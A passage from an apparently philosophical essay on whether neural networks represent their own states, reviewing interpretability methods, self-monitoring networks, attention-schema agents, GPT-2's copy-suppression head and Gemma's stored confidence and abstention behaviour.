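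The risk is greatest when researchers train a patch to have a large effect. In one example from Tanyel and Ayvaz's *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), copying a single learned direction moved a model's verdict on film reviews three times as far as switching the whole input did. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. So if the learned part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must have an effect of −2. They recommend comparing every learned patch with a patch of the whole state, which requires no training. Training the patch to match the network's own effect removed most of the excess.

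Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the next layers, but it makes the results misleading if it activates hidden pathways. They proposed a training penalty that keeps patched states closer to natural ones.

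Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested ways to tell the cases apart by planting hidden pathways in four language models. Measuring how unusual the patched state looked worked poorly, sometimes worse than chance. A better method was to hold later neurons within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well except when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unnatural. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range.

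This unsolved case is a problem for research on self-representation. To separate a state's strength from the evidence for it, researchers have to combine a normal strength with a normal photograph that would never have produced that strength. Because each is normal on its own, checking individual neurons might not reveal that the combination had activated an unusual pathway.

Transcoders bring a further risk, because the replacement model may not compute its outputs as the original does. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) measures how often the two models have the same most likely next token and how far their output probabilities differ. Its smallest replacement model matched the original on 98.7% of tokens, but two networks can produce the same output through different computations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that researchers can add error terms to make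 the replacement exact, but only for one input. Those error terms might also contain information about a state's strength that no feature represents. The safest check is to repeat the important interventions in the original model.

### Which tests the techniques can settle

| Technique | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with random-label control | Part of the information test: the information is present | Whether any component can pick it up |
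| Inspecting weights | The rest of the information test: a component could pick it up | Whether it does so on real inputs |
| Activation patching or ablation | The use test, if only the one property changes | Whether the component reads the state directly |
| Path patching | The use test for one consumer, and the same-state test if other routes stay frozen | Whether the consumer's success depends on the state |
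| Direct logit attribution | Whether the output matrix reads the state | Effects through other readers |
| Attention blocking | Whether a head needs something from a given position | Which property it needs |
| Transcoder features | Candidates for the use test | Whether the original network works the same way |
| Changing state and input separately | Part of the success test: the response follows the state | Whether training shaped the response for that reason |

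None of these techniques can settle the success test alone, because finding that a component has an effect does not establish that it has a function. A network with random weights also has components that respond to a state's strength, and patching would find them. Researchers therefore need evidence about training. They could remove only reader 2's sensitivity to strength and see whether the network does worse on its training data. If it does, they could check whether the errors depend on the strength itself or on the quality of the photograph. Saved copies of the network from different stages of training would show whether the sensitivity developed as those errors declined. Wang used such copies of the Pythia models and found that the strongest couplings appeared within the first thousand steps, though timing alone does not show what function the couplings serve.

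Interventional training gives much clearer evidence, because the researchers choose the function. When Tang and colleagues replaced a neuron's value, the correct report was the new value, whatever the text suggested. Training therefore kept the route from neuron to report because the report matched the neuron's actual value. But someone could still object that only the report represents the neuron's activity, as an inspector's record represents a thermometer's reading.

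## Small networks trained to monitor or model themselves

In a large model, researchers have to find a state's consumer and then work out what training shaped that consumer to do. Some researchers have avoided both problems by building small networks with a component trained to read or predict the network's own states. The architecture determines which states the component reads, and the training signal defines success, though researchers can still disagree about what the states represent.

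### Networks that bet on their own answers

Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, start from the idea that ordinary networks contain knowledge they can use for only one task. For example, a network trained on family trees may learn to separate Italian names from English ones, but this distinction affects only its answers about who is related to whom. They propose adding a second network that reads the first one's states.

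In one simulation, a network with 100 hidden units identified digits from the seven segments of a watch display. Those units also fed a second network, which was trained to bet high when the first network's answer was right and low when it was wrong.

The bets got worse for the first 40 rounds of training and then improved. At first the second network mostly bet low, which worked because most of the answers were wrong. By round 40 half of the answers were right, and the bets were no better than chance. Later, when most answers were right, it mostly bet high. Always betting low at the start or high at the end would also have done well, so good betting in those periods is weak evidence that the second network used anything in the hidden units.

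*Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) used similar networks to model experiments on people. In one experiment, a patient with blindsight located faint stimuli fairly well but bet badly on the answers, which suggests the patient was unaware of the knowledge behind them. The model's first network learned to reproduce its input, and its most active output unit gave the answer. Comparator units subtracted each output from the corresponding input, and the second network based its bet on a weighted sum of the differences.

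With clear stimuli, the networks were right on 80% of trials and bet well (high when right, low when wrong) on 66%. With noisy stimuli, they were right on 78.5% and bet well on 48.5%, which Pasquali and colleagues treat as the counterpart of blindsight. But the networks still bet high more often after right answers (37%) than after wrong ones (9%), whereas the patient's figures for faint stimuli were 16% and 23%. So the networks' bets still followed accuracy, and their low score came from excessive caution, since always betting high would have scored 78.5%.

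Another simulation gives better evidence about what the bets depend on. Pasquali and colleagues began by training the second network on random patterns, only half of which the first network was allowed to learn. The right bet therefore depended on whether the first network had reproduced the pattern, which could not be determined from the pattern alone. They then reset the first network, froze the second, and switched to letter strings from an artificial grammar. After long training, the first network was right on 98% of trials. High bets followed 65% of its right answers and 25% of its few wrong ones.

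This design does well on the first three tests. The comparator carries information about the first network's accuracy, the bet depends on the comparator, and the bet succeeds when the first network is right. But the comparator is a separate state, much like a reward prediction error, so the design fails the same-state test.

The digit network comes closer to passing. Its hidden units feed both the answer and the bet, so one state has two consumers, as in Carruthers's theory. Error is also possible, because a hidden pattern that resembles those that usually lead to right answers could still lead to a wrong one, and it might then falsely represent that it will produce the right digit. But with only ten possible inputs, the second network could learn which digits the first one currently gets wrong. The hidden pattern might also represent only "8", with the second network adding "probably right".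 Researchers could test the first possibility by keeping the input digit fixed, changing the hidden pattern so that the answer changes, and checking whether the bet changes with it.

In a third simulation, the first network chose cards from four decks, and the second read the first network's hidden units and bet on the outcome. Pasquali and colleagues deny that the second network represents the accuracy of the first one's knowledge, because the two learn together and causally depend on each other. The success test supports the same conclusion more simply, because the right bet depends on whether the card wins.

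The second network sends nothing back to the first, so removing it would not change the first network's answers. The researchers came close to removing it in the digit task by cutting its learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0000001. A similar change in the card task made good betting lag behind good deck choices without affecting those choices. *MAPS* (2025) extends the two-network design to reinforcement learning with one or several agents, where monitoring could affect what an agent does next.

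### Agents that track their own attention

Attention schema theory holds that the brain uses a simplified model of its attention to control that attention, as it uses a model of the body to control the limbs. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, tested whether such a model helps. Their agent had to use a paddle to catch a ball falling through a 10 × 10 grid of pixels. At every step, each pixel had a 50% chance of being black, except inside a movable 3 × 3 spotlight, where the only black pixel was the ball.

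A second 10 × 10 grid, the attention schema, showed where the spotlight was. The controller, a network with three layers of 200 units, read both grids and a record of earlier steps, then moved the spotlight and the paddle. It gained half a point for each step on which the spotlight contained the ball and lost half a point for each step on which it did not. It also gained 2 points for catching the ball or lost 2 for missing it.

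After 150,000 training games, the agents scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking. Blanking the schema after training greatly reduced the score, but this could be partly because the controller had never received a blank schema. Agents trained without a schema are a fairer comparison, and they scored only about 0.4. In principle, they could have inferred the spotlight's position from the noise-free patch. Wilterson and Graziano acknowledge that they might have learned to do so with a larger network or more training.

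The schema passes the use test and probably passes the success test. A black pixel is reliable evidence of the ball only inside the spotlight, so the controller needs information about where the spotlight is. But the spotlight is part of the game program, not the controller's network, so the schema is more like a representation of where one's torch is pointing than of a state in one's head. The schema is also separate from the spotlight, so it would fail the same-state test even if the spotlight were inside the network.

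The agent didn't have to learn this schema, because the program copied the spotlight's position into it. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, gave an agent a second grid containing a black square that it could move as it liked. No rule linked the square to the spotlight after the first step. They also removed the record of earlier steps. The agent nevertheless came to depend on the square:

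| Condition | Tracking score (maximum 4) | Catching score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent controls the square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square always copies the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Square moves at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Square removed after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Agent trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The square gave only partial information about the spotlight's position. A separate network identified that position among 64 possibilities with 60% accuracy from the visual grid alone, and with 81% accuracy from the grid and the square together. Piefke and colleagues conclude that partial information about attention is enough to control it.

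This is a better example for teleosemantics, because training shaped the same network both to place the square and to use it at the next step. But what the square represents is less clear. With no record of earlier steps, the agent had few other ways to carry information forward, so the square might have helped by storing the ball's direction. The agent scored equally well when the square was an exact copy of the spotlight, which shows that the spotlight's position is enough, but not that the learned square worked by supplying it. One could test this by moving the spotlight without changing the ball's path, then checking whether the square had to match the spotlight or the ball's path for the agent to recover.

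Piefke and colleagues also found a case where the square carried information that the agent made little use of. When every pixel outside the spotlight was black, the spotlight was easy to see, and moving the square at random hardly reduced the agent's performance. The learned square still carried more information about the spotlight than a randomly moving one did.

Later work applies the idea to attention inside a network. Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, added a module to transformers that takes the attention scores A, compresses them into a small set of learned codes, and reconstructs them as Â. The model then computes its attention weights from A + Â. The training loss was

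L = L_task + λ(L_reconstruction + L_codes)

With the module, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 96.7% on a pair of tasks with images of triangles. On a set of eye-disease tasks, the best version reached 83.46%, compared with 83.44% without the module. The ordinary transformers had nothing in the module's place, so extra capacity could explain some of the gains.

Here the description is of the network's own attention, and a later step uses it. But it's doubtful that accuracy makes the description useful. A perfect reconstruction would only double every score. If two scores were 1 and 0, their weights would change from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.88 and 0.12, which sharpens attention without adding new information. The task rewards attention to the right parts of the image, whether or not Â matches A. The reconstruction loss does reward a match, but that loss is used only during training.

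A model of attention might also be useful for understanding others. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) reports preliminary experiments with several agents, in which those that used the schema as a recurrent internal control performed best. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that learning to predict its own attention helps a network predict the attention of other agents. A consumer that judges another agent's attention succeeds when its judgment matches that agent's attention, so this benefit is not evidence that the representation is about the network itself.

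Wilterson and Graziano say that their agent is conscious in one sense, because it has a simple version of the information that leads people to say they are aware. But *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) points out that explaining why a model of attention helps with control doesn't explain why it should produce reports of awareness. The agent's controller is a consumer of the attention schema, but nothing in the agent uses the schema to make reports.

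### Networks that predict their own activations

The third design has no such controller. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify images or film reviews and, as an extra task, to predict some of their own hidden activations. The output layer produced both the class scores and the predictions. With a for the n activations and â for the predictions, the loss was

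L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) ‖â − a‖²

where L_c is the classification loss and the weights w_c and w_s set the importance of each task.

The extra self-prediction task made the networks simpler. The weights in their final layer were less spread out, and they effectively used fewer parameters, by one estimate. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, though it rose slightly on film reviews. The smallest handwritten-digit networks failed to learn the main task properly when the weight on self-prediction was 20 or 50.

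The networks became simpler because training can reduce the error by changing either the prediction or the value being predicted. Suppose a hidden unit has the value 4 and the output layer predicts half of it, so the squared error is 4. Training could improve the prediction, or it could shrink the unit's value to 2, which would lower the prediction to 1 and the error to 1. In the digit networks, the output layer reads the same layer it has to predict, so in principle it could succeed by copying each value.

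Premakumar and colleagues deleted the self-prediction outputs before measuring complexity. These outputs contain information about the network, but nothing in the network uses them at run time, so deleting them cannot change its classifications. In an earlier simulation by Cleeremans and colleagues, a second network took five hidden units of the first network as input and reconstructed all 35 of the first network's units. For a while it did this better than the first network identified digits, but nothing used the reconstruction either.

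A network may not use a self-prediction even when it receives one as an input. In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie (2026) built a recurrent agent that looked for food and avoided predators. One module predicted the agent's hidden states five steps ahead, and another produced a confidence score and a measure of surprise. In the first version, the agent received the modules' signals as extra inputs but did not use them. The confidence score hardly varied, and changing it by 0.5 had almost no effect on which action the agent chose.

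Xie then connected the signals to action selection, so that the part choosing actions received the predicted future state directly. In a changing environment, the ratio of food eaten to deaths was 0.90 for the first version and 1.08 for the second (p = 0.06). But an agent with no self-monitoring scored 1.03, and a larger agent with none scored 1.18. So the second version has a plausible run-time consumer, but there is no good evidence that this consumer chooses better actions because the predictions are accurate, since the extra inputs might help regardless of what they contain.

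*From Prediction to Self* (2026) also tested recurrent networks, using an extra loss to make them encode whether they were currently acting. In one group, the network's actions affected a signal that it had to predict. After the researchers removed the extra loss, the encoding remained 94.9% accurate in that group but fell to 53.9%, near chance, in a control group. The paper attributes this to selection pressure, but the researchers had frozen all the parameters, so nothing could select for or against the encoding during that period. A simpler explanation is that the effects of acting kept supplying the first group with the information, in which case the result does not show that use preserves self-information.

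Self-prediction can also help for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found that predicting the network's next internal state was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others, and suggests that it helps the network retain information when rewards are uninformative. *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (2025) puts the state being predicted on the main path through a language model, so later layers have to read that state. The prediction itself is used only in the loss.

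*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) proposes a more demanding test. It would train a self-model to predict what happens when someone alters part of the network, then test it on alterations that nobody had yet carried out. Accurate predictions would be much better evidence that the self-model represents the network and not just its usual inputs, though a downstream consumer would still have to use them.

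### Can a training loss be a consumer?

There is a reasonable case that a training process can count as a consumer. In the networks of Premakumar and colleagues, the training process responds to â, the network's prediction of its own activations a, and lowers the loss only if â comes to match a. No fact about the image could substitute for that match. The process has a function because people designed it, and Shea already treats a learning process as a consumer in his account of reward prediction errors.

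The loss's disappearance after training isn't a decisive objection. On Millikan's theory, content depends on history, so a beaver's tail slap still means danger when no other beaver is there to hear it. If the loss was a consumer during training, the finished network's predictions could keep the content they acquired then.

The more serious problem is that a loss function scores predictions without relying on them. A lead pellet fools the frog because the frog's prey-catching system acts on a false signal. If â is 2 and a is 4, the training process calculates the difference from both numbers, so it needs nothing to stand in for a and doesn't act as if a were 2. But a false error signal could make it change the weights too much or too little. Shea's argument therefore supports attributing content about the mismatch to the error signal, but not attributing content to the prediction.

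The loss also seems to play the wrong role to count as a consumer. Natural selection gave the parts of a frog their functions, but it does not consume the frog's signals. Likewise, training can give a network's parts their functions without being one of the mechanisms that use its states. If scoring a state were enough to consume it, every output that a network was trained on would have a consumer. Someone who counts the loss as a consumer might accept this, since a classifier's output surely represents something even if only the loss uses it. Neander's theory can explain that intuition without making the loss a consumer. On her view, â could represent a because training gave the output layer the function of responding to a.

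A training process can rely on a state in other ways. Xie's second version multiplied the reward for exploring by 1.5 − c, where c is a confidence score. The multiplier is 0.6 when c is 0.9 and 1.2 when c is 0.3. A score that was too high would make the agent explore too little, so the training process uses the state, and errors in the state can distort training. But no term in Xie's loss rewarded accurate confidence, so it is doubtful that c had the function of being accurate.

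Even if the loss counted as a consumer, Premakumar's networks would not pass the same-state test, because the prediction â is a different state from the activations a. The output layer consumes a directly, and its success at self-prediction depends only on a. But a cannot misrepresent its own values, so this case has the same problem as the example of the thermometer and its inspector.

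## An attention head that acts on the model's own prediction

Training can produce a component that reads a network's own states without anyone designing it. The best-studied example is in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that the main role of one of the model's attention heads is to make a token less likely when earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text. They call the head 10.7 because it is head 7 in layer 10, counting from 0. Layer 10 is the second-to-last of the model's twelve layers.

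### One sentence, step by step

In the sentence "All's fair in love and war", the model has to predict "war" when it reaches "and". Words that have appeared once often appear again, so the earlier layers predict "love". Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

The head finds the right word by using the prediction as its query. Let o be the column of the output matrix for "love". Anything in the residual stream that points along o raises the score of "love", so a provisional prediction of "love" is a multiple of that direction, p·o, in the stream at "and". Let e be the vector that identifies the word "love" at its own position. The match between the two positions then includes the term

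p (W_Q o) · (W_K e) / √d

where W_Q and W_K are the head's matrices for queries and keys. After training, this term is large and positive, so a stronger prediction of "love" draws more attention to the earlier "love". With attention weight a, the head changes the score of "love" by

a × o · (W_O W_V e)

which is negative, because the value and output matrices turn e into a vector that points away from o.

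Suppose the only candidate tokens are "love" and "war", and the earlier layers give them scores of 12 and 10. The model would give "war" a probability of 12%. If head 10.7 lowers the score for "love" by 3, the probability of "war" rises to 73%.

### Evidence from weights and ablation

McDougall and colleagues checked both steps in the weights for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, a query made from a prediction of the token matched that token's key better than any other key. For 84.7%, the token's own score was among the ten that fell most when the head attended to it. The exceptions were often function words such as "of" and "the".

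GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to score output tokens, so a head that only detected repeated words might pass the first check. To rule this out, the researchers made the query from the model's encoding of a word it had just read. The match was much weaker, so the head responds to the prediction of a word rather than to its presence at the current position.

They then measured how much of the head's direct effect on the output copy suppression explains. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the stream predicted most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' scores. They compared this with replacing the head's whole direct effect by its average:

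share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

D is the average divergence between the altered model's output probabilities and the normal ones. The share was 76.9%.

That figure is somewhat inflated. Many other late heads scored above 50% on the same measure, and the calculation used the head's real attention weights. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only the direction of the predicted token, the share fell to 25%. It rose to 61% after they added related words, such as plurals, and fitted two adjustments for each token. So the head's query also uses something else, which they could not identify.

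### Self-repair

Backup components are one cause of self-repair, in which later parts of a network make up for the removal of earlier ones. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the removed head's direct contribution

Suppose one head adds 1 to the score and a later head responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, and self-repair is −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7.

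McDougall and colleagues studied this with sentences that introduce John and Mary and then break off at "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be "John". Three "name mover" heads copy "John" to the output. Head 10.7 lowers the score of "John", the correct answer, but not by enough to change the model's prediction. After the researchers removed the name movers, head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, suppressed "John" less. This accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Backup heads also began to copy "John".

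Self-repair alone is weak evidence that a model monitors itself. Rushing and Nanda found it across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and perhaps 30% of it came from the rescaling step. Removing a head usually shortens the vector in the residual stream, so rescaling amplifies what remains. Nothing suggests that training gave the rescaling step the function of repairing predictions.

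In a narrower experiment, McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to the two suppressing heads with activations from other prompts, leaving the sentence unchanged. Before the replacement, both heads attended more to "John" than to the first "Mary". Afterwards, the difference in attention was only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. The heads' attention therefore depended on the output of earlier components, not only on the words in the sentence.

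### What later work found in larger models

The published version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reported similar heads in Pythia models with up to about 6 billion parameters and in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion. Each head had a much smaller effect in Llama-2, perhaps because larger models divide the same function among more heads. On the sentences about John and Mary, the Llama-2 models had no clear division between heads that promoted the correct name and heads that suppressed it.

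Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B do something similar when they list three cities in a country. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) reports that the MLPs raise the scores of all three answers at every step, including any the model has already given. Late attention layers then attend to the earlier answers and lower their scores. This looks like copy suppression, but a head could have the same effect by lowering the score of every city already on the list, whether or not the model was about to repeat it.

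A broader kind of correction is common in recent models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer has just written. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, which shows that the correction depends on the strength of that output. However, these layers correct layer outputs in general rather than predictions of particular tokens, and GPT-2 does not show the pattern.

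Two other cases show that a network can lower a token's score without reading its own prediction. In the small networks of *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), one head suppresses what another copies, but the two run in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot read the copying head's output. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", mainly in Gemma 3 12B. The model weakens its retrieval of "Madrid" and promotes a favoured alternative such as "Paris". It does not seem to use "Madrid" to determine what to exclude, which may be why the eight models they tested repeated the original answer in 37–71% of cases.

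### A fact about the model or about the text?

If head 10.7 uses the prediction of "love" as information, that information could be "I am predicting 'love'". A deflationary reading, "'love' is a likely but overrated continuation", still refers to the model because the model is doing the rating, even though it sounds like a fact about the sentence. A reading purely about the text would have to be something like "'love' comes next in 27% of sentences like this one".

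Suppose that this is true and that "war" comes next in the other 73%. Scores of 9 for "love" and 10 for "war" would then be right. Lowering the score for "love" by 3 is ideal if the earlier layers give it 12, but makes the prediction worse if they give it 9. The sentence is the same in both cases, so it can't alone explain why the head's response helps in one and harms in the other. The head's output is added to the prediction it responds to, so whether it helps depends on how much that prediction contributes to the final score.

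An experiment on head 11.10 supports this. McDougall and colleagues removed head 10.7's output from what later components received, but left it in the sum that produces the final scores. The model's average loss rose by 0.0016. When they left the connection to head 11.10 intact, it rose by only 0.0008. Without that connection, head 11.10 received the prediction as it was before head 10.7 reduced it, so it presumably suppressed the same token again. The text had not changed, but head 11.10's input no longer matched the model's current prediction. These effects are small, and restoring the connection made little difference to the divergence in output probabilities, but this is the right kind of evidence for the success test.

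The text normally determines the prediction, so a sceptic might argue that training never rewarded the head for following one rather than the other. This isn't quite true of GPT-2. Its training used dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero, so the same sentence could produce a stronger or weaker prediction. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the Pythia models trained without it and still have heads of this kind, though weaker ones. But even without dropout, a type of sentence explains the head's success only together with the model's tendency to overrate repeated words in such sentences. In Shea's terms, the text plays a mediated role.

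On Papineau's scheme, the head's content is that the model's current score for "love" is too high, because that is the condition under which lowering the score improves the prediction. "I am predicting 'love'" is not quite right, because it explains when the head acts but not why acting helps. Head 10.7 improves predictions on average, but it makes them worse almost as often as it makes them better. Whether the score is too high depends on both the model and the text, much as a reward prediction error depends on both an estimate and a reward. The condition can also fail to hold. In "New York, New York", a prediction that "York" follows the second "New" would be correct, and suppressing it would be a mistake.

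This answer assumes that training kept the head because it corrects inflated predictions. McDougall and colleagues found some support for this, since removing the head's direct effect changed the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They caution that this may be incidental, and that a head may have formed for a different reason than the main function it serves later.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed three Pythia models through training on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Early in training, the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, wrongly preferred the repeated name and was right only 32% of the time. Copying heads were already active, but the head that would later suppress the repeated name put less than 1% of its attention on the name's second mention. A thousand training steps later, it put 85% there. Putting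 the fully trained head's weights into the early model closed 35% of the gap between the model's early and final preference for the correct name. In the two larger models, the same procedure closed 68% and 41% of the gap.

This order is expected if suppression develops to correct copying, and the transplants show that the learned weights help do this. But Dahiya and Blondin did not test whether these heads respond to the model's prediction or to the repetition of the name in the text, so the result supports only part of the explanation of head 10.7.

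### Whether the prediction represents itself

The provisional prediction passes the information test because it is in a form that head 10.7 can use as a query. It also does well on the use test, although the researchers replaced the name movers' whole output, not just the strength of the prediction. The success test favours interpreting the prediction's content as partly about the model.

This case improves on the earlier ones most in the same-state test. Head 10.7 reads the prediction itself, whereas a reward prediction error is a separate signal about an estimate, and the betting networks mostly relied on a separate comparator. In the sentences about names, the largest contributions to the head's query come directly from two of the name movers, whose output also raises the score of "John". The output matrix and head 10.7 therefore both consume the same state. The output matrix turns it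 into a score, and head 10.7 acts against it.

It is still unclear whether the state has a different content for each consumer. If it did, a copied prediction of "love" would mean both that "love" is likely to come next and that this prediction is too strong, which is strange but not contradictory. A simpler description is that the prediction is only about the text, and that head 10.7 produces a new state that corrects it. Like the inspector with the thermometers, the head has direct access to the prediction and doesn't need a stand-in for it. Head 11.10 went wrong only because researchers gave it an altered copy of the stream.

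Millikan has a better reply here than in the thermometer case, because training shaped the copying heads and head 10.7 together to reduce a single loss. A stronger reply would need one property of the prediction that could misrepresent another property of it. The unexplained part of the head's query might be such a property. In the sentences about names, this part comes from the same name movers that write the prediction, but it does not point along the predicted token's direction. If it indicates that the model reached its prediction by copying, researchers could add it to a prediction the model reached in some other way. If head 10.7 then suppressed that prediction too, the state would be misrepresenting its own origin.

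## A stored confidence state and what reads it

Head 10.7 acts on a prediction while the model is still choosing its next word. Models can also assess an answer they have already written, as when a user asks how sure they are. Three Google DeepMind studies looked for the internal states behind such assessments and the processes that use those states. They suggest that in one case a single state has two consumers, a report of confidence and a decision whether to answer. They also provide evidence about whether such a state concerns the question, the answer or itself.

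### Computed on request or stored in advance

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers. They tested it on trivia questions, 77% of which it answered correctly. The prompt showed the model a question and its earlier answer. A newline followed the answer, then instructions to choose one of ten phrases ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally a colon, where the model gave its choice.

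One hypothesis is that the model computes its confidence at the final colon, by attending back to the question and answer. Another is that it assesses the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result at the newline and retrieves it later. The newline is a good place to look for a stored confidence state because it comes after the question and answer but before the request for a rating, so the causal mask prevents the request from influencing the model's state there.

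The researchers first tried steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations. To make the vector, they took the average activations from 25 high-confidence trials and subtracted the average activations from 25 low-confidence trials, using only trials with correct answers. Adding the vector at the newline raised the model's stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, with the strongest effect at layers 21–25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but at layers 30–35, as expected if the information moved from the newline to the colon. Steering at the token just after the newline had no effect.

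They then replaced the answer's tokens with averages so that the model could no longer tell what the answer was, and its confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the newline's original state at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's state recovered none. A partial recovery is roughly what we would expect if the newline stores confidence, since the answer was still missing everywhere else.

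Neither experiment rules out that the newline just holds a copy of the answer, which the model assesses later. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues moved newline states between questions. When they gave a high-confidence question the newline state from a low-confidence question, the model stated lower confidence, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The reverse swap raised its stated confidence. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence caused some disruption but no comparable shift.

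### From the answer to the stated number

To trace the route, the researchers blocked attention between particular positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed the number on about 10% of trials, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Stopping it from attending to the newline changed the number on about 21%, mostly when the block covered layers 30–36. Stopping the newline from attending to the answer had a similar effect at layers 22–28. The order of the layers fits a path from the answer tokens to the newline, then to the final colon and the stated number.

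This path is only part of the mechanism. With the original prompt, preventing the colon from attending to the newline had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through more than a hundred tokens of instructions. Preventing every later token from attending to the newline changed the response on about 20% of trials. When the researchers prevented all later positions from attending to the last token of the answer, half of the responses changed. When they let only the newline attend to that token, the figure fell to 20%. They did not identify which attention heads read the information, so they located the consumer only by its position and approximate layers.

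The newline played a similar role for mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, and in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before it answers, replacing the newline's state with an average did not disrupt the reports. Information about confidence was also spread through the reasoning, so the state at the final colon may have drawn on other positions.

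### More than token probability

Activations at the newline help explain stated confidence even after accounting for the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. This counts against the simpler explanation that the model just reads its confidence off those probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the probabilities in six ways, including the average, the lowest and the highest. Together the six summaries explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the newline activations explained a further 38%. The 38% figure comes from layer 40, slightly later than the layers where the final colon seems to read the newline, so it may include some information that arrives too late for the colon to use.

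The interventions give a more direct reason to doubt the simpler explanation. The state at the colon just before the answer produces the probabilities for the answer's first token, but steering it, restoring it or replacing it with an average did not change the stated confidence. The same interventions at the newline did change it on the same trials.

The stored state contains information beyond token probability, but the model's stated confidence was still slightly worse than average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC scores were 0.71 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

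### Deciding not to answer

The second study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), examines a different use of confidence. In the first phase, four models answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, and had to choose one. To get a "calibrated" confidence, the researchers adjusted the probability of the chosen option to match how often the model was right. In a separate pass, the models stated their confidence in words. The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

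GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 64% to 69%. Its calibrated confidence from the first phase predicted which questions it would decline, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or topic. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

For causal evidence, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B at the last token before its answer. Without steering, it abstained on 28% of questions. Averaged over layers 30–40, the strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7%. The effect is large, but it is less clear that the steering vector represents confidence. The researchers built it from trials chosen by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining, so it partly captured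 a tendency to abstain. They also attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so such a shift is almost the same as abstaining less.

A later phase told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. They abstained more as the threshold rose, and first-phase confidence still predicted whether they abstained. They did not weigh confidence and the threshold equally. One extra point of confidence offset a 1.8-point rise in the threshold for GPT-4o, but only a 0.66-point rise for Gemma.

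Verbal confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers took calibrated confidence into account. This is surprising because verbal confidence was worse than calibrated confidence at predicting whether an answer was right. In Gemma, its AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance, compared with 0.63 for calibrated confidence.

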